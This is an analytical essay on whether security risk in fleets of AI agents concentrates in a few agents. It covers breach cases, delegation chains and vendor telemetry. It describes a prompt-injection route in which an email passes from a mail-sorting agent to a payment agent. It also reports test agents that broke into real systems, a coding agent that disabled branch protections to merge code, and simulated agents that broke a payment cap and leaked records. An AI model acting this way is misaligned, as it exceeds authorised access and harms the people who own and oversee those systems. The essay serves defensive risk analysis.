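The attackers in the Microsoft case were Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024), they tried a few common passwords on a limited number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid triggering alerts. One password opened an old account in a test environment. The account lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

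From there the attackers found an old test application with elevated access to Microsoft's main corporate systems. They took it over, created more applications, and used the test application to grant the new ones a role that could open staff mailboxes. TechTarget's *Microsoft: Legacy account hacked by Russian APT had no MFA* dates the first access to November 2023. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024, after the attackers had reached some senior leaders' email. Microsoft says its current policies would require multi-factor authentication if a team set up the same environment today. The old environment predated that protection, and nobody had updated it.

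Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's delivery network, had a narrower escape. In October 2023, attackers broke into Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, and obtained thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare wrote at the time that its response team had identified the full scope of the compromise and contained it. The company meant to replace all the stolen credentials so that the old ones would stop working. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that staff left out one access token and three service accounts because they mistakenly believed that nothing used them.

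The attackers began trying those four credentials in mid-November. The token let them reach Cloudflare's Atlassian system, which holds its internal wiki and its database of software bugs. They used one of the service accounts, which had administrator rights over the bug database, to create a user account that looked like an ordinary employee's and to install software that gave them lasting access. They viewed 120 of the company's 11,904 code repositories and probably copied 76. On 23 November, they added the service account to an administrator group, which sent an automatic alert to Cloudflare's security team. The team shut the account down 35 minutes later.

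The attackers didn't reach customer data or Cloudflare's global network, but the clean-up was very expensive. Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and kept much of its technical staff on the work until 5 January. Counting only stolen data would miss most of what those four credentials cost the company.

Two cases can't establish how often attackers get in this way, but a survey of 5,000 IT and security leaders, Sophos' *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026), gives some indication. Among the 510 whose organisations failed to stop their most serious identity attack in time, 40.6% named weak management of machine identities as a cause. Respondents could pick several causes, and this one included abandoned service accounts, keys left in program code and credentials that never change.

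The survey also lacks a comparison with organisations that stopped the attack. Only 34% of all respondents said their organisation rotates or audits such accounts at least weekly, so weak management may be nearly as common where nothing went wrong. Sophos, which sells security services, itself puts privileged identities in the highest-risk category, ahead of machine identities in general.

### When a low rating is wrong

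A low rating often depends on a belief about what an agent can't reach. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discovered that it had been wrong about what Claude could reach in some of its tests. These tests used simulated targets to measure how well Claude could break into computer systems, and Anthropic's instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access.

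After OpenAI disclosed in July that some of its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The programmer Willison (2026) notes that the earliest incident was in April, so about three months passed before Anthropic found it.

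The first search covered 141,006 test runs, of which six were involved, or about one in 23,500. That rate isn't the chance that a connected agent will break into something, because many of the runs may have had no connection. Anthropic later raised the number of incidents to four, and a wider scan found no others as serious. The same partner had built all the tests concerned, so one false belief affected a whole group of agents. A reviewer who read each agent's instructions would have found the same false statement every time, so somebody had to test the connection itself to find the error.

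These agents' job was hacking, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. A careful rater would have given them a high score for what they could do and a very low one for what they could reach. When risk is calculated by multiplying such scores, one near-zero score makes the total low however high the others are. If that score is wrong, the lowest-rated agent in the fleet can be one of the most dangerous.

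Smaller rating errors also add up. If risk and ratings are both lognormal, with σ = 2 for risk and a correlation of ρ between their logarithms, then the thirty top-rated agents out of 1,000 hold a share Φ(2ρ − 1.88) of the total risk, where Φ is again the cumulative bell curve.

| Correlation between rating and risk | Share of risk in the 30 top-rated agents | Share in the other 970 |
|---|---|---|
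| 1 (perfect ratings) | 55% | 45% |
| 0.7 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 90% |
| 0 (ratings are useless) | 3% | 97% |

The distribution of risk is the same in every row. With a correlation of 0.5, which would be respectable for many kinds of forecast, the low-rated agents account for four fifths of the risk, even though risk is quite concentrated. This seems to me a better argument that the low-rated agents matter than any count of sensitive connections, because it doesn't depend on agents being alike.

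### Hidden privilege

Supporters of the concentration view can reply that both break-ins support their view. The attackers got into Microsoft through a test account, but they reached the mailboxes through an application with elevated access. Cloudflare's case shows even more clearly that the harm depended on what each credential could reach, because the company had neglected four credentials in the same way. One opened only an isolated environment with no sensitive data, and the attackers got nothing useful from it. Another carried administrator rights, which they used to secure lasting access.

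On this reading, the accounts that did the damage were powerful, not low-risk, and nobody had ranked them properly. The answer is a better ranking that includes old and idle accounts. Microsoft advises other companies to check the privileges of every identity and to look harder at those of identities no longer in use, which fits this reading well.

I find the reply convincing about where the harm came from, but it assumes that a team can find these accounts. Microsoft probably could have, since a list of applications with elevated corporate access should have included the old test application. Cloudflare's case is less clear. It knew about the four credentials but was wrong about whether anything used them. A ranking by permissions would have put the administrator account above the isolated one, but perhaps not near the top of a list of thousands. A ranking also leaves out any agent that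 is missing from the inventory.

Picking low-rated agents at random for close review wouldn't solve the problem either. If ten dangerous agents are hidden among 960 with low ratings, thirty random reviews have about a 27% chance of including at least one of them. An automatic check of every agent's permissions is much more likely to find one, if permissions are what make those ten dangerous.

The strongest argument for securing the many low-rated agents is that doing so can prevent breaches. Cloudflare would have closed off the route its attackers used if it had rotated every stolen credential, including those that seemed unused, and it wouldn't have needed to know which ones were powerful. Multi-factor authentication on every account would probably have kept Midnight Blizzard out of the test environment. But neither case is an example of an account with truly narrow access causing a large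 loss by itself, and the Arrakis figures don't include one either.

Microsoft's test account comes closest. The company's description doesn't suggest that the account had broad permissions of its own, so a reviewer who looked only at its permissions might reasonably have rated it low. It was dangerous because the attackers could use it to reach the test application, and from there the mailboxes.

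## The case that risk lies in the connections between agents

Some researchers expect AI agents to be dangerous in the same way as Microsoft's test account. They think a team could rate every agent correctly and still miss the main danger, which comes from what agents can get each other to do. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, that failures "do not decompose across individual agents", so companies have to govern the system as a whole.

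### How delegation extends an agent's reach

An agent delegates when it asks another agent to do part of a job. The second agent usually acts with its own permissions, so the first can cause actions it has no permission to take itself. The first agent's effective reach therefore includes the permissions of every agent it can delegate to, directly or through other agents.

Suppose a company has five agents. The scores below use Parkinson and colleagues' weights (read 1, write 3, administer 9).

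| Agent | Permissions | Can delegate to | Score for own permissions | Score for effective reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website agent | Write pages, administer the web server | Nobody | 12 | 12 |
| Payment agent | Read bank balances, administer payments | Nobody | 10 | 10 |
| Invoice agent | Read contracts, write invoices | Payment agent | 4 | 14 |
| Sales reporter | Read sales figures and the price list | Nobody | 2 | 2 |
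| Mail sorter | Read email from outside | Invoice agent | 1 | 15 |

Although the mail sorter ranks last by its own permissions, it ranks first by effective reach. An attacker could exploit this by posing as a supplier and hiding an instruction in an email. The mail sorter would pass the request to the invoice agent, which would write an invoice and ask the payment agent to pay it. The attacker's text would reach the payment system in two steps, without anyone stealing a key or any agent exceeding its permissions.

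A dangerous combination of abilities can also be spread across several connected agents. If one agent can see private data, a second takes in untrusted text and a third can send information outside, a reviewer who checks each agent for all three abilities will miss the combination.

Effective reach is an upper limit on what an attacker can do, because a malicious request may fail at any handoff. Suppose strangers have a 20% chance per year of taking control of the mail sorter, and each of the two handoffs between it and a payment lets a malicious request through half the time. The yearly chance of a fraudulent payment is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%, and if such a payment costs $1 million, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. With five handoffs, the chance would be about 0.6%. Long chains therefore add much less risk than short ones, unless agents hardly ever refuse each other's requests.

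That $50,000 doesn't clearly belong to any one agent. Switching off any of the three would remove all of it, so each could be said to account for 100%, and the shares would add up to 300%. Calculating a top share requires dividing risk among agents, and here any division is a convention. The team can still compare remedies, such as having a person approve new bank details before the payment agent acts.

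Security researchers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the hypothetical example of an agent that installs software updates and can write to every file on the company's devices. An employee outside the IT department asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the employee couldn't have deleted the logs directly. Reid and colleagues think language models are particularly prone to this, because developers don't generally train them to question the authority of whoever sends an instruction.

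A company can't solve the problem by forbidding agents to do anything the requester couldn't do alone, because that rule would also block useful services. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives the example of a payment gateway, which moves money for customers who have no direct access to the banking system. The payment is legitimate if the customer was entitled to *cause* it. By that test, the gateway is acting properly, but the payment agent in the five-agent company is a confused deputy, because the stranger who wrote the email wasn't entitled to cause a payment.

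### Narrowing permissions at each handoff

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a "transitive delegation problem", in which the final action has a valid login but is no longer tied to what the user authorised. It finds that several early proposals address this by passing on less authority at each handoff. For instance, an agent that retrieves documents for a summary shouldn't receive permission to edit them.

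*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that no action in a chain of agents can exceed the original grant of permissions if two conditions hold. Each handoff must pass on only a subset of the permissions that came with the request, and a checkpoint must verify that subset before any action occurs. The proof is by induction, since a subset of a subset is also a subset of the original.

In the five-agent company, the attack would fail at the first handoff, because the mail sorter has no right to write invoices and so can't pass one on. Genuine invoices that arrive by email would be blocked too. To let those through, the company would have to give the mail sorter a narrow right, such as filing invoices from known suppliers up to a certain amount. A reviewer looking at the mail sorter alone would see that right. So if every handoff meets the theorem's conditions, rating agents one by one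 no longer hides this particular danger.

Common tools for building agents don't meet those conditions by default. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) ran attacks on the LangGraph framework, inspected the code of two others, CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The three frameworks leave all such limits to the developer. MCP ties each token to one server, but doesn't narrow permissions when one agent hands work to another.

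Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents' access. They also simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker takes over an agent that has received delegated work. The attacker could take all 8,100 possible actions in the simulated company if agents passed on the same token unchanged, and an average of 1.5 if a checkpoint narrowed the token's access. The 8,100 figure follows from the setup, because they gave the token access to everything. The more informative result is that the checkpoint took only about 2.6 millionths of a second per decision, so companies can't cite delay as a reason to leave it out.

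### Failures that spread through a graph

In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose that banks keep their inventory of agents as a graph. Each agent is a node, and an edge runs from agent A to agent B if B uses A's output or calls A as a tool. If A fails its tests, the system blocks A's descendants, which are B and every other agent downstream of A.

Narayanan and Nagaraj tried this on an invented inventory of 17 agents with 15 edges, and forced an agent that directs trades to fail. The system blocked exactly its six descendants and left the other ten agents running. This result holds by construction, as they point out, because the rule is to block descendants. The simulation shows that the rule works as intended, but it isn't evidence about how failures spread in real companies.

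The graph is more useful for checking whether connections would change the ranking of agents. A count from the published list of edges gives six descendants for the trading agent, four each for the agents that decide on credit and add up portfolio risk, and three for the agent that reports capital. Narayanan and Nagaraj's scoring formula puts these four agents in the top tier, and together they have 17 of the 26 descendants in the inventory (counting an agent once for each agent upstream of it). A team that reviewed the top tier without using the graph would therefore have covered the agents with most of the descendants.

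That is partly because no agent in the lowest tier has any descendants. The inventory has no low-rated agent upstream of powerful ones, as the mail sorter is, so it can't be used to estimate how common such agents are. A bank that had recorded the connections between its own agents could repeat the count in an afternoon, and a low-rated agent with many descendants would be an obvious candidate for review.

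Delegation also fits awkwardly into the model, which requires a graph without loops. The invoice agent uses the mail sorter's message, and the mail sorter may use the invoice agent's reply, so edges can run both ways. Narayanan and Nagaraj handle loops by treating each pass as a new node, up to a fixed number of passes.

### When every agent keeps to its own limit

Narrowing permissions doesn't help if every agent stays within its permissions and the harm comes from the total. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Microsoft and two universities, tests for this kind of failure in simulated companies. In one company, an opportunistic customer asks five service agents in turn for compensation. Each agent can pay up to its own limit without approval, but the company caps each customer's total compensation at $40 a quarter. Three payments of $15 would exceed the cap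 even if every agent were allowed to pay $15.

The agents together broke the cap in 47 of 60 runs. All ten language models that Ma and colleagues tested did so at least once, but six runs per model are too few to compare them reliably. When put under more pressure to perform, the agents made larger payments and checked the customer's payment history less often.

The case is a little weaker because the agents could have looked up earlier payments, so a reviewer who examined one agent closely might have noticed that it often didn't. But the reviewer would have had to know about the cap and see why the check mattered, and nothing in the agent's permissions would have indicated either.

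In another simulation, an agent delegated a colleague's question to a specialist agent with access to confidential records. Restricted information reached someone who wasn't entitled to it in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but never did. When the records concerned staff, it revealed performance ratings in 21 of 30 runs but never revealed anyone's pay. The models apparently treated some kinds of data as secret regardless of who asked, and didn't check whether the requester was entitled to the rest.

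Ma and colleagues then repaired the connections without changing the models. For compensation, they added a shared record of the running total, and for delegation, they passed the requester's permissions along with the request. Neither failure occurred in 20 new runs, and the agents still answered every delegated question. I think these repairs are better evidence for the connection view than the failure rates, because the same kind of agent went from failing often to not failing at all. However, the tests used only one model, and 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of well over 10%.

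The failure rates are weak evidence about real companies, since Ma and colleagues designed the simulations to make such failures visible. The study also contains evidence that errors often don't persist. In a simulation about a sales discount, wrong information appeared at a handoff in 96 cases, and later steps caught 60 of them before the final email to the customer. Narayanan and Nagaraj's rule treats every descendant of a failed agent as contaminated. That is a sensible precaution when deciding what to switch off, but a team that used the rule to estimate risk would overstate the damage.

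### Shared files, tools and vendors

Few companies have deliberately connected agents across departments so far. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups, and report that companies rarely designed agents to work together in mid-2026. The main exception is coding tools, in which one agent hands parts of a task to several helper agents. Otherwise, agents are more likely to interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

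Shared files can be enough to spread an error. Reid and colleagues describe the AI Village, a public experiment where agents built on several companies' models share a chat and a file system. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days looking for it, even though people kept telling them it wasn't real. Agents may also connect in ways that nobody planned. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report from the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated with one another.

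Agents that never exchange a message can still use the same tool server, a program that holds the credentials for a database or other service and carries out agents' requests. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, analysed the code of 6,137 published MCP tool servers and found 2,846 (46.4%) vulnerable. Some of these never check a caller's permission, and others check once and then accept requests from any caller. If the payment agent had logged in to a server of the second kind, the mail sorter could use the same login without delegating to anyone.

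The 46.4% is probably too low for the servers that Huang and colleagues managed to classify. Their breakdown lists 2,554 secure servers alongside the 2,846 vulnerable ones, so 53% of these 5,400 servers are vulnerable. Popular servers were no less likely to be vulnerable. Of the 66 with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, 43 (65%) were vulnerable, compared with 52% of those with 50 stars or fewer.

However, these are public code projects, and the study doesn't show how many companies run them or how. A vulnerable server on one employee's laptop that only that employee's agent can call is much less dangerous than one that a whole department shares. The most serious flaws were also rarer. In a separate check of 87 popular projects related to MCP, eight had flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely.

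The best real example of a dangerous shared component is Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales enquiries. Many businesses had connected Drift to their Salesforce customer databases, and Drift stored the access tokens. According to The Hacker News (2025), attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and later took customers' tokens from Drift's cloud systems. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the attack, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that the thieves used the tokens from about 8 to 18 August to copy large amounts of data, which they then searched for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

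Google's analysts knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. One analyst said that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers", and 22 companies had confirmed by September that they were affected. That count is a lower limit, since companies may not know what they lost or may prefer not to announce it.

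Drift shows why a customer's own ratings could be misleading. A reviewer at one of those companies could have seen that Drift had access to the sales database, but not that Salesloft kept everyone's tokens where one break-in could expose them all. The losses also happened together. If 700 companies each had an independent 1% chance per year of losing data through a chat agent, about seven would lose data in a typical year. If they all depended on the same vendor, and it had a 1% chance per year of a break-in that exposed them all, none would lose data in most years, but all 700 would in about one year in a hundred. Drift isn't an example of one agent misleading another, because the attackers didn't need to trick the chat agent.

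Agents inside a company can similarly share one connection. A thief who stole its key would have the access of every agent that uses it, however the team had rated each one. Access can also remain in place after it is needed. In data from Nudge Security's customers, access that employees grant to AI tools lasts until someone revokes it, often long after the employees have stopped using the tool (Markovic, 2026, *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*).

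### Whether hubs bring concentration back

People who believe that risk is concentrated can reasonably reply that if a few tool servers, vendors and shared logins link most of a company's agents, risk is concentrated in those hubs. The team should rank components as well as agents, and spend some of its thirty reviews on the highest-ranked components.

Reviewing the most widely used tool servers first could be very efficient. Suppose 1,000 agents each use one of 50 tool servers, and the servers' popularity follows Zipf's law, so that the second most popular has half as many users as the most popular, the third has a third as many, and so on. The top five servers would then serve 507 of the agents. Five server reviews could therefore address weaknesses in the servers that half the fleet uses, while thirty agent reviews would cover only 3% of the fleet.

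Counting the agents that depend on a component is a crude measure, though, for the same reason that counting permissions is. A server that gives 400 agents the weather forecast matters less than one that lets three agents change employees' bank details. The team would have to weight each component by what an attacker could do through it. The team would also need a record of which agents use which components.

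Some hubs are also worth creating. The checkpoint that narrows permissions is one such hub, because every request has to pass through it. Dantuluri and Sundi's results assume that nobody has broken into it. A company that installs one replaces many weak points with a single strong one, which then belongs at the top of the review list.

Ranking hubs would still miss the five-agent company's problem. The mail sorter, the invoice agent and the payment agent form a chain in which no agent connects to more than two others. To find such a chain, the team could start at the payment system and trace backwards through every agent that can call it, directly or through others, until it finds one that reads text from outside. Most companies have far fewer systems that can move money than they have agents, so the search could start from a short list even if the dangerous agents are scattered across the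 fleet.

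## What records from deployed agents show about concentration

If a few agents carry most of a fleet's risk, the riskiest 1% of agents in each company should account for far more than 5.6% of its risk, the share expected under an exponential distribution. Companies that build or monitor agents published a good deal of telemetry in 2026, but none of it gives this share, mostly because it counts tool calls, sessions or whole organisations instead of agents. The telemetry suggests that kinds of agent differ only moderately in how often they do something risky. If risk is still very concentrated, that is probably because some agents' mistakes do far more harm than others'.

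### Single actions

The largest set of records comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message) made by customers' Claude agents through Anthropic's public API. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 on two measures: how much harm could follow if something went wrong, and how independently the agent was acting. By Claude's judgement, 0.8% of the calls were irreversible, 73% had a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

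Anthropic sells Claude, so it benefits if agents look safe, but it discloses weaknesses in these figures. The 73% is an upper bound because manual checks found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Claude also couldn't distinguish real work from tests, and Anthropic thinks several of the riskiest groups of calls were security evaluations.

A bigger problem for triage is that the share of calls that are irreversible doesn't show what share of agents make them. Suppose 1,000 agents make 1,000 calls each. At 0.8%, 8,000 of those calls are irreversible. They could all come from eight agents that only email customers, or from all 1,000 agents making eight each. Anthropic can't tell these cases apart because it has no reliable way to link one API request with the next.

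Busy agents are also overrepresented in a sample of calls. If 100 coding agents make 1,000 calls a day each and 900 other agents make ten each, the coding agents are a tenth of the fleet but make 92% of the calls. Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, but a much smaller fraction of the agents could have made them.

Even with linked calls, a scale from 1 to 10 can't show a heavy tail. If 1% of agents scored 10 and the rest scored 1, the top 1% would account for only 9% of the points, whereas they account for 37% of the risk under a lognormal with σ = 2. Anthropic intends the scores for comparing actions with each other, so a 6 doesn't mean twice the harm of a 3. It also published averages for clusters of similar calls, which hides the extreme ones, and left out clusters with too few calls or customers. A dangerous agent would therefore not appear at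 all if only one company ran agents of that kind.

The clusters are more useful for checking whether dangerous access and high autonomy go together, as they should if the concentration view is right. Anthropic found few clusters that scored high on both. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk but only 3.2 for autonomy, while calls that traded cryptocurrency automatically averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk. But the overlap would be small even if the two scores were unrelated. If a tenth of clusters scored high on risk and a tenth on autonomy, chance alone would put 1% of clusters in the overlap. "Few" could be more or less than that, so it doesn't show whether risk and autonomy go together.

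Anthropic also found, slightly less reassuringly, that humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as searching for unknown security flaws. However, a complex task doesn't necessarily involve sensitive access.

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, and reports two figures for how long turns last. A turn is the time Claude works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. By early January 2026, one turn in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes, or 60 times the median. If turn lengths followed an exponential distribution, that threshold would be only ten times the median. The longest 1% of turns would account for 16% of all working time under a lognormal distribution fitted to the two figures (σ of about 1.3),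 and 21% under a fitted Pareto distribution (α of about 1.5).

The time Claude works without a person stepping in is clearly more skewed than an exponential distribution. But these times are for individual turns, and the same user may start both a ten-second turn and a one-hour turn, so the skew across agents could be much weaker.

### Risky sessions

Pluto Security, which monitors companies' use of AI, counts events that are closer to harm. Zorz (2026), in *Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker*, reports that Pluto's software produced 74,037 findings rated Medium risk or higher in September and October 2026. Of these, 55% were tool misuse, in which an agent endangers data or systems with a tool it has legitimate access to. For example, one coding agent couldn't merge a change because of the project's protection rules, so it switched the rules off, merged the change and switched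 them back on. Hijacking by prompt injection made up under 1% of the findings.

These proportions matter for the argument that risk is the product of access, autonomy and exposure to untrusted text. An agent that never reads a stranger's message can still misuse its tools, so low exposure protects it less than multiplying the three factors implies. Hijackings could still account for as much of the total risk as tool misuse, but only if each did at least 55 times as much damage on average. That is conceivable, since a thief, unlike a careless agent, looks for the most valuable data.

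Pluto also rated whole sessions automatically. In September, it rated 10.2% of sessions that produced code as Medium risk or higher, compared with 10.6% of those that produced automations or agents and 3.2% of those with other output, such as documents or messages. Yotam Perkal, the company's director of security research, concludes that risk depends more on what gets built in a conversation than on who builds it. The link between risk and what gets built is well supported, but showing that it matters more than who builds it would require rates for developers and non-developers, which Pluto hasn't published.

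A threefold difference is far from a heavy tail. If all agents ran the same number of sessions, and every coding agent had risky sessions at three times the rate of every other agent, the top 1% of agents could account for at most about 3% of the risky sessions, whatever the mix of agents in the fleet.

Agents also differ in how often they run. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026) gives an average of 6.45 launches per machine per day for Claude Code and 2.15 for OpenAI's Codex, at companies with more than 100 Claude Code users. Cyberhaven, which sells data protection software, points out that a tool with fewer users can therefore generate most of a company's agent activity. Even if the agents with the highest rate of risky sessions also ran three times as often as the rest, the top 1% would account for at most about 9% of risky sessions.

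Group averages can hide much larger differences between individual agents. A few coding agents might have risky sessions every day while most have none. But an agent's rate of risky sessions can't exceed 100%, which is only about ten times the average for coding sessions. The damage from a mistake has no such limit, and deleting a customer database may do a million times as much damage as deleting a scratch folder.

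Suppose the damage from a mistake varies across a fleet as a lognormal with σ = 2, every agent runs equally often, and half of the agents write code. If all agents made mistakes at the same rate, the top 1% would carry 37% of the risk. Adding Pluto's threefold difference in mistake rates between coding agents and the rest raises that share to 40%. Nearly all of this concentration comes from differences in damage, which Pluto's ratings don't measure in money or data lost. When triaging, a team therefore learns more about concentration from what each agent could damage than from how often it triggers an alert.

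One of Pluto's more alarming figures is little evidence for or against concentration. In 94% of organisations with heavy agent use (at least 1,000 sessions a month), at least one session ran with permission prompts switched off, so the agent could run commands without asking. If sessions are independent, an organisation with exactly 1,000 has a 94% chance of at least one such session when the chance per session is only 0.28%. The prompts could therefore be off in about three sessions out of 1,000 or in all of them.

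An agent wiped a folder and everything in it on 47% of the machines where Pluto raised a Critical alert. Programmers routinely delete folders when they rebuild software, and Pluto treats these detections as pattern matches that it hasn't confirmed as attacks.

### Access and tools

Unlike Anthropic and Pluto, Token Security counts agents. Agents on employees' machines make up 68.6% of its total, and 22.2% of these have direct access to data sources, meaning databases, knowledge bases or online data platforms. That is about 152 agents in a fleet of 1,000. Token Security calls these sources "production data" in its headline, which sounds more serious than its definition, since a knowledge base may hold nothing sensitive.

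Everyone in the organisation can use 28.8% of the chat assistants connected to company systems, and 41% of the assistants with access to external tools can write as well as read. Like the agents with sensitive access in Palo Alto Networks' and Arrakis's figures, these groups are too large to cover with thirty reviews. The percentages also don't show whether a few agents in them are far more dangerous than the rest.

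Token Security's count gives a rough idea of how MCP tool servers are distributed across agents. In it, 41% of agents use one server and 15.9% use four or more. If every agent uses at least one, then 59% use two or more, and a geometric distribution (the whole-number version of an exponential) would have 20.5% using four or more. The actual tail is a little thinner than that. If a tenth of the agents use no server, the geometric prediction falls to 14.5% and the actual tail is a little thicker. The distribution therefore looks roughly exponential up to four servers. The count doesn't show how many agents use ten or twenty, and, like a raw count of permissions, it doesn't measure what each server gives an agent access to.

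Employees have never used 65.4% of the connected chat assistants they created, but the assistants' access remains active. In a fleet of 1,000 such assistants, 346 would take all the actions. A ranking by actions would score the other 654 at zero, while a ranking by permissions might put some of them near the top. Anthropic's and Pluto's records exclude unused agents, so they don't measure the danger that Arrakis found in dormant agents that outsiders can start.

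Token Security doesn't give the number of agents or customers, so readers can't tell how precise the percentages are or whether a few large companies dominate them.

*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) provides the closest thing to a published concentration figure. It scored 100 agent products on how easily an attacker could take them over, how much damage could follow, and how good their defences were, and found nearly all of them exposed to hostile documents. Forty of the products fell into a group called "Exposed Giants", which accounts for 60% of the total "risk budget". Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* defines this group as products that score at least 5 for attack surface and below 7 for defence.

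DTEX (2026), which sells software for detecting insider threats, comments that "a minority of agents are carrying the majority of the exposure". That is correct, but the Exposed Giants are 40% of the products and hold 60% of the risk, so on average each has only 2.25 times the risk of a product outside the group. In an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed, the top 40% would hold 77% of the total. The Exposed Giants may not be the 40 riskiest products, so the top 40 could hold more than 60%, but nothing here suggests that three or four products dominate.

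Help Net Security describes risk in this sample as "effectively bimodal", with agents that execute tools in one group and the rest in the other. Tool execution alone explains 76% of the variation in the damage score. A security team could use it as a quick first sort, which would make the dangerous agents easy to recognise but leave too many to review.

Product scores also miss most of the variation within a fleet. If a company ran 600 copies of the same coding agent, all would get the same score, even if one ran on the database administrator's laptop and another on an intern's. Adversa AI's *Attack Surface × Blast Radius × Defense Controls* explains that the method rates each product's default configuration from public evidence. Neelou and colleagues warn that customers' settings can change the score by more than the gap between classes of agent. Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026) presents the rating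 as independent, and the project had contributors from several standards and security organisations, but Adversa AI led it and sells AI security.

### Whether broad access predicts incidents

Reviewing the most powerful agents first makes most sense if they also cause more incidents. Teleport (2026), which sells software for controlling access to company infrastructure, commissioned interviews with 205 security and infrastructure leaders, held in December 2025. It reports that 76% of organisations whose AI systems had excessive permissions had experienced or strongly suspected an AI-related security incident, compared with 17% of those that gave AI only the privileges needed for the task at hand.

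The incident rate across all respondents was 59%. If every organisation belonged to one of the two groups, about 146 had over-privileged AI and 59 didn't, so the 17% incident rate in the second group represents about ten organisations. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The survey's definition of AI is broader than agents alone. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, it also includes machine-to-machine communication and operations run from chat windows.

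On a page about the survey, Teleport says that applying least privilege "decreases incident rates by 4.5x". That treats a correlation as a cause. The simplest alternative explanation is fleet size, because larger fleets have more agents that could cause an incident and are probably harder to keep within least privilege. If every agent had the same 1% chance of an incident per year, whatever its permissions, a company with 142 agents would have a 76% chance of at least one incident, and a company with 19 agents would have a 17% chance. It is quite plausible that fleets differed this much in size, since Teleport's respondents worked at organisations with anything from 500 to more than 10,000 employees.

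Hindsight could also contribute. Respondents judged for themselves whether their AI had too much access, and someone who has just dealt with an incident is more likely to think it did.

The survey gives good reason to suspect that the groups differ in more than their permissions. Teleport's *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) reports an incident rate of 72% for organisations that were confident in their AI deployments and 33% for those that weren't. A more likely explanation than confidence itself is that companies that use AI heavily are both more confident and more exposed to incidents. Heavy use might also explain part of the difference in incident rates by permissions.

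Even if excessive permissions do cause the extra incidents, a team would still not know which of its agents to review, because the survey recorded whether an organisation had an incident, not which agent was responsible. A careless company might monitor none of its 1,000 agents and give 100 of them broad permissions, yet all its incidents could come from the other 900. Inferring from differences between groups that the same differences hold between the members of a group is an ecological fallacy.

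If Teleport's difference did hold between agents, permissions would be well worth using in triage. If incidents occur independently, rates of 76% and 17% correspond to averages of about 1.4 and 0.19 incidents per organisation, nearly an eightfold difference. In a fleet of 1,000 where 100 over-privileged agents each cause eight times as many incidents as each of the others, reviewing thirty of those 100 would cover 14% of incidents, compared with 3% for thirty agents chosen at random. Even then, 86% of incidents would come from agents that nobody reviewed.

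A better test would compare agents that do similar work at the same company but have different permissions. They would share a security team, employees and a definition of an incident, which would rule out most alternative explanations.

### The missing curve

A concentration curve shows what share of the total the top 1%, 5%, 10% and so on account for. None of these sources publishes one for the agents in a fleet, although several vendors probably have the data. Evoke Security sells agent monitoring and can see tens of thousands of agents, according to Rebholz in *Evoke Data*. He lists the most common problems, such as agents with unlimited permissions and users who paste passwords into prompts, but gives no counts. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI agents* (2026) draws on records of agents that customers built with two of its tools, and breaks down their use by industry and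 region. It counts only agents in use during a 28-day period, so a curve from these records would leave out dormant agents.

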